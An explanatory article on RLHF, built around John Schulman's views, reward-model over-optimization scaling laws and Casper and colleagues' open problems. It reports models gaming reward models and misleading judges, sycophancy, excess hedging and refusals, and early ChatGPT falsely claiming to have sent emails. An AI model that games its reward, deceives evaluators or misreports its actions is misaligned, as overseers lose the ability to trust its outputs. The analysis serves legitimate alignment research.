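# John Schulman on reward hacking and the limits of RLHF

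## What is RLHF, and why does Schulman think models need it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare answers and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that answer questions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led that work for ChatGPT and has spoken publicly about why models need RLHF and where it goes wrong.

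RLHF comes late in a model's training. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any style. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since web pages do both. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that training after this stage aims instead for outputs that people will like and find useful.

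### The pipeline on one prompt

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version of the pipeline that most later work followed. They applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and called the result InstructGPT. One of their sample prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

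The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A labeler, a contractor who writes example answers or judges which of two answers is better, writes a good list of five ideas. The base model learns to imitate that list and labelers' answers to other prompts, about 13,000 prompts in all. After this step, the model's output is already an attempt to answer the prompt.

The fine-tuned model then writes several lists for the career prompt. One might offer five concrete suggestions, another only four, another a page of platitudes. A labeler ranks between four and nine such answers, and each ranking breaks down into pairs: six pairs from four answers, 36 from nine. On these pairs a reward model trains. It is a language model whose final layer puts out a single number, a score for the answer, in place of a next word. Its loss on each pair, the quantity that training drives down, is

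−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In words: the reward model treats the gap between two scores as a forecast of how likely a labeler is to prefer the first answer, and it pays for forecasts that turn out badly. Suppose it gives the concrete list 1.5 and the platitudes 0.5. The gap of 1 amounts to a 73 percent forecast that the labeler prefers the concrete list, and if the labeler does, the loss is 0.31. Had the scores been the other way round, the forecast would have been 27 percent and the loss 1.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the labeler's direction, and pushes hardest where the reward model had the order wrong. Only differences matter. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the labelers' own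 example answers an average of zero.

Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some labelers and tested them on others, and the models picked the preferred answer 69.6 percent of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler would.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, comes last. The policy, meaning the language model in training, receives the career prompt, writes a list and gets a score from the reward model. No person looks at the list. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The algorithm here was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. The policy does not train on the raw score, though. It trains on

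r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the supervised model from the first step gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs about 2.3β. An answer whose probability has not changed costs nothing. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far those outputs have moved from the starting model's. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation of the labelers, and a policy that chases its score too far ends up exploiting its errors.

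In a 2022 interview with Robin Chauhan on the TalkRL podcast, Schulman described the last two steps as a loop. After some reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the researchers collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. Ouyang and colleagues did less of this repetition than his description suggests, since most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

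### Where Schulman speaks from

Schulman came to language models from reinforcement learning, the subject of his doctorate at Berkeley. He told Chauhan that GPT-3 changed his direction, and his reason concerned the reward function that an algorithm such as PPO needs. In a benchmark or a simulator, somebody writes that function in code, but for most real uses nobody can, so people have to look at what the AI did and decide whether it was good.

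He then worked on WebGPT (2021), a model that searched the web and wrote answers with citations. It was trained with the same sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning. People want to ask follow-up questions, so his team made the next version conversational. That line of work became ChatGPT. According to a biography at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, he co-led the OpenAI team responsible for post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, from 2022 to 2024.

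In August 2024 Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic. He said he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, according to his announcement, quoted in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025). He added that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He stayed at Anthropic about five months before joining the startup, which Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had founded. It is now called Thinking Machines Lab, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduces Schulman as its chief scientist. He made his fullest statements of the case for RLHF in 2021, 2022 and 2024, while he was building it at OpenAI.

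### The case for a final training step

Schulman's 2021 post *Frequent arguments about alignment* is a dialogue between a Skeptic, who doubts that alignment needs special research, and an Advocate, who wants more of it. Schulman says he "mostly" endorses the Advocate but that the Skeptic makes some decent points. The Advocate's lines are therefore good evidence of Schulman's opinions, though he may not agree with every one.

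The Skeptic opens by suggesting, as many machine learning researchers thought at the time, that a powerful enough model will have learned the difference between the truth and common misconceptions, and between human smiles and human wellbeing. On this view, we only need to ask properly, by setting up a conversation with "a wise and benevolent AI advisor" and letting the model fill in the advisor's half.

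The Advocate grants that the model has the knowledge but denies that this settles anything. A base model is trained to imitate its corpus, so if typical authors get something wrong, the most likely continuation of a text on that subject is wrong too, whatever else the model has learned. Schulman explained the mechanism to Chauhan. To continue a prompt well, he said, a base model has to work out what sort of author wrote it, and it will continue a post from a stock-tipping forum quite differently from a newspaper article. It probably also computes whether statements are true, since that helps with prediction, but truth is only one input among many. Further training can at least narrow the model to the most truthful part of the internet. He hoped that reinforcement learning would go further and get models to aim at truth itself, but he conceded that it would be hard to tell whether it had.

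The Advocate also argues that prompting is itself a form of training. Nobody knows that a prompt is good until they have tried it on a range of inputs, and trying many prompts and keeping the best one optimizes a few words of text against a dataset. In the Advocate's view, someone who says "just prompt it" is already training the system, but badly, so a final training step is unavoidable and the choice is how to do it. The Advocate suggests imitating high-quality data from trusted experts, using reinforcement learning to optimize the right objective even where it is hard to measure, and using models to help people with both.

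This seems right as far as it goes, but a critic might distinguish choosing a prompt, which leaves the model's weights alone, from RLHF, which changes them to raise a score. A commenter on the post made this point. People use a base model for something other than predicting text, the task it was optimized for, and the commenter thought this made it safer because no training had rewarded it for gaming its users' goals. An explicit optimization step removes that advantage. Schulman's own Advocate raises a similar worry, warning that smarter models will be better at gaming reward functions. Schulman argues that the final step is necessary, and his argument does not depend on the step being safe.

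Both arguments reflect Schulman's idea of alignment. He told Chauhan that he thinks of it mostly as getting a model to try to do the right thing, as distinct from making it capable of doing so. He also agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an AI should stay uncertain about what people want, and called RLHF a practical step towards that. This is generous to RLHF, because a reward model of the kind described above gives each answer a single number with no measure of uncertainty. Any openness to revision comes from people collecting more comparisons.

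### InstructGPT as a test of the argument

Schulman co-authored the InstructGPT paper, though he told Chauhan that he was not a core contributor and mostly helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and training details. The paper's results are directly relevant to his claim about prompting.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Many of these prompts were requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's public test page. To evaluate the models, labelers compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

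For the 2021 argument, the most important comparison is between InstructGPT and GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of every request, and the winning text was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a set of prompts. The Advocate had described this same prompt search, including the dataset. It reduced the rate at which labelers preferred InstructGPT from 85 to 71 percent, which left most of the gap in place. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations did not close the gap either, since labelers chose InstructGPT over a model trained only that way about 73 percent of the time.

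The evidence on truthfulness points the same way but is weaker. InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the supplied text, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it was truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. InstructGPT also tended to hedge on easy questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward humility and the reward model had learned to do the same.

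The preference figures are limited because the labelers who judged the models were largely the people whose choices had trained them. A separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference wasn't confined to the labelers who had supplied that data, but both groups came from the same vendors. The 2022 experiment established that training on a group's preferences produces answers that this group, and people hired in much the same way, like better than the answers a good prompt can get.

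### About thirty examples

In his 2024 interview with Patel, Schulman said that when users asked early versions of ChatGPT to send an email or call a car, the model would reply that it had done so, even though it couldn't. The team wrote some examples in which the assistant explains that it can't do what was asked, and mixed them into the rest of the training data. Schulman did not remember the exact number but put it at "something like 30 examples". After training, the model also replied that it lacked all sorts of abilities that the examples didn't cover.

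If the recollection is accurate, it fits his view well. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model what email is or what a chat program can do, but they can show it which of its many possible responses is wanted. But this is an anecdote, not a published experiment, and he describes the data as worked examples for the model to follow, without mentioning pairwise comparisons. It supports the need for a final training step more than the need for RLHF in particular. He gave Patel a separate reason for reinforcement learning: models have trouble fitting human-written answers exactly, however good the answers are, so one round of imitation would not have produced ChatGPT. That takes several rounds in which people correct or score the model's own answers.

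### RLHF's place today

In 2022, nearly all training after supervised fine-tuning was RLHF. That stage now also includes training on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer. For programming and mathematics, this gives researchers a reward they can write in code, which Schulman said he had lost when he moved away from simulators.

The models from Schulman's own company show how far post-training has shifted toward reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced the company's first open-weights model, which it trained from scratch and which anyone can download and modify. According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, its post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from other developers' open models, whereas InstructGPT had used labelers' answers. Most of the computing then went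 into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million scored attempts at synthetic and human-made tasks, known as environments. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the successor's gains partly to "a large, unified RL run".

Human preferences are still used in training. Thinking Machines' Tinker service lets outside developers fine-tune models, and InfoQ (2025) reports that its library of recipes includes preference optimization as well as reinforcement learning. In a job advertisement copied on Jobverse, the company seeks researchers who can combine human feedback, preference data and synthetic examples. Preferences are still needed because many requests are open-ended. In the InstructGPT data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of customers' prompts. No unit test can score five ideas for regaining enthusiasm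 for a career, so the reward has to come from somebody's opinion of the answer, either directly or through a model.

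## What happens when a model is trained too hard against a reward model?

When no automatic check exists, the policy trains on a prediction of somebody's opinion. Schulman's 2023 invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, was about this substitution. The conference put the recording behind a paywall, so the talk is known mainly from its abstract and attendees' accounts. In the abstract, Schulman wrote that the true objective is often too hard to compute, so we construct "a locally-valid approximation" and optimize that. He described RLHF as a chain of such approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what we want and what we get.

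### From what people want to what the model does

Someone who asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career presumably wants to like their job again. Nobody can measure that during training, so the first approximation is a choice between two lists, made for them by a contractor who doesn't know them. The second is the reward model's prediction of such choices, and the third is the policy trained on those predictions.

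That the reward model is only "locally valid" matters most at the last step, because training moves the policy away from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. Schulman said on Talk RL that this is worse than meeting unfamiliar data by chance, because optimization pushes the policy toward the particular unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates. He called them "targeted out of distribution examples".

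In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his RLHF Book, machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert credits the talk, which he attended, with listing three types of error. He defines them in *Lecture 9* of the accompanying course. Approximation error arises because a reward model can't fit people's preferences perfectly. For instance, a single score can't represent two groups of labelers with opposite tastes. Estimation error arises because the reward model sees a limited number of comparisons and learns their random quirks. Optimization error, as Lambert defines it, arises when the policy trains too hard against the reward model. (Statisticians usually use the term for nearly the opposite, an optimizer that stops short of the best solution.) A larger reward model should reduce approximation error, and more data should reduce estimation error, but neither helps where the labelers chose badly.

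Lambert's account of the talk, *Specifying objectives in RLHF* (Interconnects), gives Schulman's definition of over-optimization: optimizing the proxy "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse". This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy also earns high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what people wanted. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), citing the talk, lists verbosity, hedging, self-doubt, repeated phrases and refusals among the symptoms in ChatGPT.

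### A reward model in place of people

Schulman had already measured the effect with his OpenAI colleagues Gao and Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Plotting how the true objective changes during optimization requires judging the policy's answers at many stages, and the differences between stages are small, so it takes many judgments. Collecting that many from humans was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead.

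Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average to zero on both scores and measured the gold score in standard deviations. The optimization did not use the gold score, just as ordinary RLHF has no direct access to what people think of each answer.

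They optimized in two ways, using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but always keeping the top-scoring answer amounts to using a different policy, whose KL divergence from the original has a simple formula. Keeping the best of n is roughly like drawing only from the top 1/n of answers, which would give a KL of ln n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a companion post, gives the corrected figure as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

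One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy of 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

### The two curves

Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted them against d = √KL, because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy and its square root therefore behaves more like a distance. If R is the average gold score, the curves are

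best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty.

The score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is βd. In both cases, a smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d.

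If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n (invented constants), the peak is at d = 2, where KL is 4.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Picking the best of 22,000 answers does about as well as picking the best of six, but takes several thousand times as much compute. With 24 million answers, the gain disappears entirely. The proxy score rises throughout the table, so anyone watching only that score would see steady progress.

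The reinforcement learning curve shifts from rising to falling more gradually, because ln d grows more slowly than d. It also takes far more KL to reach its peak, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. They also don't trust the reinforcement learning formula near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Because a curve with two free constants can fit many datasets, the best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it still held. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, the true KL never exceeds 0.69, however large n becomes.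 For long answers, which almost never repeat, the formula is close.

### Why the true score falls

Gao and colleagues offer an interpretation of the two constants. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then raises both the gold score and the noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If they vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise. Gao and colleagues connect this effect, called regressional Goodhart, with α because it makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy predicts. If the noise is well behaved, however, the effect can't make the gold score fall.

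"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in answer quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the proxy far from its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will eventually write answers that are too long. The paper connects this failure with β, the coefficient for the decline in its formula, which shrank steadily as reward models grew.

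Another possible cause is heavy-tailed error in the reward model, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that with such errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, even under a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty leads to policies of arbitrarily high true value. How well the penalty works therefore depends on the size of the reward model's worst errors, which is hard to judge from ordinary accuracy figures.

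### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of reward model size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the best attainable gold score for a given reward model. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes, but the result counts somewhat against Lambert, who lists bigger policies among the remedies.

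More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data helped a good deal, while four passes over the same data didn't help at all. Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data size, and nobody proposed one until four years later.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also explained the early rise in the true score. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and ln n is roughly the KL, so the true score should climb with √KL. The amount of data also limits the true score, and this limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of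 comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40 percent. The KL a run can reach before the true score stops improving should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The slow growth is more certain than their exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, but a square root of the number of comparisons explained only 80 percent. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to avoid over-optimization by collecting more of the same comparisons.

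In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at any given KL but left its gold score unchanged. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point. The wider gap between proxy and gold conflicts with Lambert's claim that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on training settings. Early stopping is still useful, and Lambert calls the penalty the main lever in practice. But it requires knowing roughly where the gold score peaks, and without a gold model, finding that peak takes new human judgments.

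New judgments can also go into a new reward model, as in the loop Schulman described to Chauhan. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for it. Splitting a distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, gives

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is βd ln k more than a single long run. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and they did not test either assumption.

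Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran Schulman's loop for four rounds with small open models. Over-optimization shrank over the rounds, with most of the improvement in the first three, but some remained after the fourth. The diminishing gains are consistent with the formula, since ln k grows more slowly as k increases. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Starting each round from the original model was the safest choice, because policies continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

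### How well does a gold model stand in for people?

The riddle gives one reason for doubt. When the policy wrote 30,000 answers, the winner was a wrong answer about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the 0.48 for the correct answer, a sponge. In the experiment this counts as an improvement, because the gold score is the truth by definition.

The set-up probably also makes the problem look milder than it is. The gold model's judgments are always consistent, whereas InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed. The gold and proxy models were built on GPT-3, so they may both miss flaws that a person would catch. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring. They say the experiment's main limitation is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

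Lambert complained on Interconnects that public research on over-optimization relied on simulated reward models, and was surprised to find Schulman "pretty convinced" by the resulting scaling laws. Some evidence from human data supports Schulman. In OpenAI's summarization work, the true objective began to fall after a KL of about 10. In an experiment that Lambert recounts, Anthropic researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The rise and fall of the true objective is well supported, but the constants in the scaling laws were fitted to one family of models from 2022.

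Gao and colleagues use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where a policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their scaling laws may break down once models are capable enough. Models have advanced far since 2022, so a smooth curve from that year can't rule out a sudden failure now.

### Objective mismatch

Using a gold model also simplifies the problem, because in practice developers have no single true score to plot. Lambert and Calandra point out that RLHF has no numerical connection between the reward model, the policy and the tests used to evaluate the result. Developers choose a reward model for its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which usually peaks at 60 to 75 percent. They train the policy until the reward climbs steadily, and then they run benchmarks. At each step they assume that a good result on one measure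 will lead to a good result on the next. Lambert and Calandra call the failure of this assumption objective mismatch, a term from robotics and control, where the most accurate model of how the world behaves is not always the best one for completing a task.

Lambert and Calandra extend Schulman's chain more than they contradict it, and they cite his talk in support. They mainly add that the evaluation is also a proxy. A developer who searches for training runs with smoothly rising reward may be selecting for over-optimization, and weak benchmarks won't reveal this.

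Later evidence mostly supports them. *Direct preference optimization*, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, removes one of the three connections. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve, d(α − β ln d), also fits such methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. So over-optimization doesn't require a separate reward model. By October 2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treated the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces as established.

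Lambert and Calandra concede that the root of the mismatch may be that human preferences have no formal objective. If so, a reward model of any size has no fixed target to approximate, and what it learns depends heavily on the people whose choices it is trained on.

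## Are human judges the hard limit, as Casper and colleagues argue?

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), a mostly academic group, made the broadest case that RLHF has limits better engineering can't remove. Their paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists 23 problems and sorts them by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or training the reward model and policy together.

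Casper and colleagues also labeled each of the 23 problems tractable or fundamental. Better methods within RLHF could deal with a tractable problem, but overcoming a fundamental one "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". Of the ten problems they labeled fundamental, four concern human feedback, four the reward model and two the policy.

Casper and colleagues use "fundamental" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. They say that better practice can ease many fundamental problems, and they count human carelessness as tractable although nobody can eliminate it. They admit that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems isn't sharp. It also depends on what counts as RLHF, since a person who judges answers with an AI's help is still giving human feedback. So "fundamental" roughly means that RLHF alone won't solve the problem, though it may still help. Schulman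 and Casper's group don't appear to have debated this in public, so this comparison relies on their separate statements.

### Judges who can't tell, and judges who can be fooled

Two of the ten claims concern the judges' abilities. One is that people evaluate difficult work badly even when they have all the information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Schulman agrees that this is a problem. He has long wanted models to help people judge, and his 2023 lecture at Berkeley included a segment on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising capable models with limited human time and skill. He also told Patel that some of OpenAI's contractors were at least as good at labeling as the researchers, and much more careful. Such care reduces careless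 mistakes, but even careful people can be unable to check an answer.

The other claim is that people can be misled, so a policy can game their evaluations with answers that only sound right. Schulman described the same incentive to win approval when he spoke to Patel, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He said RLHF "does feel very safe" because the model is only trying to write a message that pleases a person and has no concern with anything else in the world.

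These views are compatible, because Schulman was talking about models turning against people and Casper's group about models deceiving them, which Schulman's reassurance doesn't cover. Training a policy only on approval of its text gives it little incentive to seize a data center, but it does give it an incentive to sound sure when it isn't.

Schulman disagrees more directly with the claim that optimal reinforcement learning agents tend to seek power. He found it hard to imagine why a model asked to code an app would first want to take over the world. He acknowledged that an instruction like "make money" might lead to bad behavior, and that long tasks involving tools might reward strange intermediate steps. But nothing he told Patel rules out the much milder example that Casper and colleagues give for chatbots, in which a question-answering model has an incentive to steer people away from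 topics on which it scores badly.

Casper and colleagues mostly agree with Schulman about the reward model. They argue that it can generalize badly even from correct labels and that optimizing an imperfect one leads to reward hacking, and they cite the over-optimization study that Schulman co-wrote. They are more wary of his remedy, which is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Answers that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data and answers that it underrates disappear, so people get fewer chances to correct the underrating. They still consider this problem tractable.

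They also claim that a policy can learn the wrong goal even if every reward was correct, because another goal would have earned the same rewards in training. Schulman didn't discuss this failure with Patel, and the examples of generalization he gave were all favorable. For instance, a model fine-tuned only in English behaves well in Spanish, and a preference model trained for helpfulness works to some extent on technical questions it wasn't trained on.

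### Why imitation can teach a model to guess

Schulman's own argument about the limits of labelers concerns what they don't know about the model. In his Berkeley lecture, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), he argued that supervised fine-tuning isn't enough to prevent hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote out the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

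A labeler asked when a footbridge in a small town opened might look it up and write "1931", and fine-tuning then makes that answer more probable. If the model had picked up the date in pre-training, it learns to answer such questions from memory, as intended. If it hadn't, it may memorize the date, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may learn to answer any question about an obscure bridge with a definite year, in which case it will make up a year for the next bridge it is asked about.

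If the labeler wrote "I don't know" instead, a model that knows the date would learn to withhold it. The labeler can't choose the right example without knowing what the model knows. Goldberg points out that developers who fine-tune their own models on ChatGPT's answers have the same problem, because those answers fit what ChatGPT knows, which may differ from what their models know.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plain answer scores 1 if right and −3 if wrong, a hedged answer ("possibly 1931") scores 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, a plain answer scores 4p − 3 on average and a hedged answer scores p − 0.5.

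| Chance that the guess is right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 30% | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The best policy is to answer plainly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above five-sixths, hedge when it is between a half and five-sixths, and otherwise say "I don't know". Nobody has to find out what the model knows, but the model does need some internal sense of how sure it is, and Schulman told Patel that models have this to a degree. Wrong answers must also be penalized, because otherwise a guess always beats "I don't know".

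Goldberg notes two practical difficulties. A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so developers may have to start with some supervised examples. Once a model has learned to say it, it may do so too often.

Schulman offers no experiment to support his argument, and one reader of his post cited evidence against it. In the InstructGPT experiments, the model with only supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than the models that also had RLHF. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The test covered only answers drawn from a supplied text, while Schulman's argument is about questions that a model answers from memory, so the result doesn't refute him. It shows that RLHF doesn't reduce every kind of fabrication.

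A more serious difficulty is that ordinary RLHF doesn't produce a reward like the one in the table, because comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues treat this limitation as fundamental because richer feedback takes more effort to give. In their example, a judge always rates option A as worth 1, but rates option B as worth 10 in 40 percent of cases and overlooks its value in the rest, rating it 0. Comparisons favor A, although B is worth 4 on average even by the judge's own estimates. Likewise, a labeler may always rank a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. That order is correct, but it doesn't determine that the penalty should be −3.

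The labeler also has to recognize a wrong answer. Schulman's method removes the need to know what the model knows, but someone still has to find out when the bridge opened, which is easy to look up. The labeler may be unable to judge a long proof or an unfamiliar program, and then the first claim of Casper's group applies in full. Goldberg suggests having people write reference answers and a separate model check whether the policy's answer means the same. This takes the human judge out of the scoring, but only where someone could write a correct reference answer.

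### Long answers and bullet points

Labelers also shape how models write. Patel asked Schulman why chatbots sound so alike, with their formal tone, bullet points and frequent use of the word "delve". Schulman thought some labelers might be pasting the task into their favorite chatbot and submitting its answer, so that one company's model learns to write like another's. Casper and colleagues had raised the same concern a year earlier and classed it as tractable.

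Schulman partly attributed long replies to labelers judging one message at a time. A short clarifying question might lead to a better conversation, but it looks incomplete beside a reply that covers every possibility. Casper and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between cost and quality, because long conversations take more effort to judge and developers therefore collect fewer of them. "Fundamental" seems too strong, since a company could pay for judgments of whole conversations without giving up RLHF.

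His remaining explanation was that people do like bullet points, structure and big dumps of information. He wasn't sure how much of the style came from these preferences and how much from quirks of training. He also wondered whether output speed mattered, since someone watching words appear slowly wants the model to get to the point, while someone who gets the whole answer at once can skim.

Patel had also asked whether the loss function was to blame, and Schulman's explanations were mostly about people and data. Casper and colleagues describe a cause in the algorithm. Reinforcement learning favors giving the highest-scoring kind of answer nearly every time, which reduces variety, an effect called mode collapse. The training objective from the first section shows how strong this can be. The policy that maximizes it gives each answer a probability proportional to

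π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

Suppose labelers prefer bullet points to plain paragraphs only 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. If the starting model used each style equally often and β is 0.1, the optimized policy will use bullet points about 148 times as often as paragraphs, even though no labeler made a mistake.

### When the person who asks is also the judge

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Casper and colleagues mention it under both the problem of biased evaluators, which they call tractable, and the problem of misled evaluators, which they call fundamental. They were unsure how much of it RLHF causes.

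Schulman has proposed a more specific cause, quoted in Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). He said that whether the person who wrote the prompt or someone else judges the answers is an "important and understudied" question. He said sycophancy probably results when the same person does both, especially when that person is the user. This is plausible because, unlike a stranger rating the reply, someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good.

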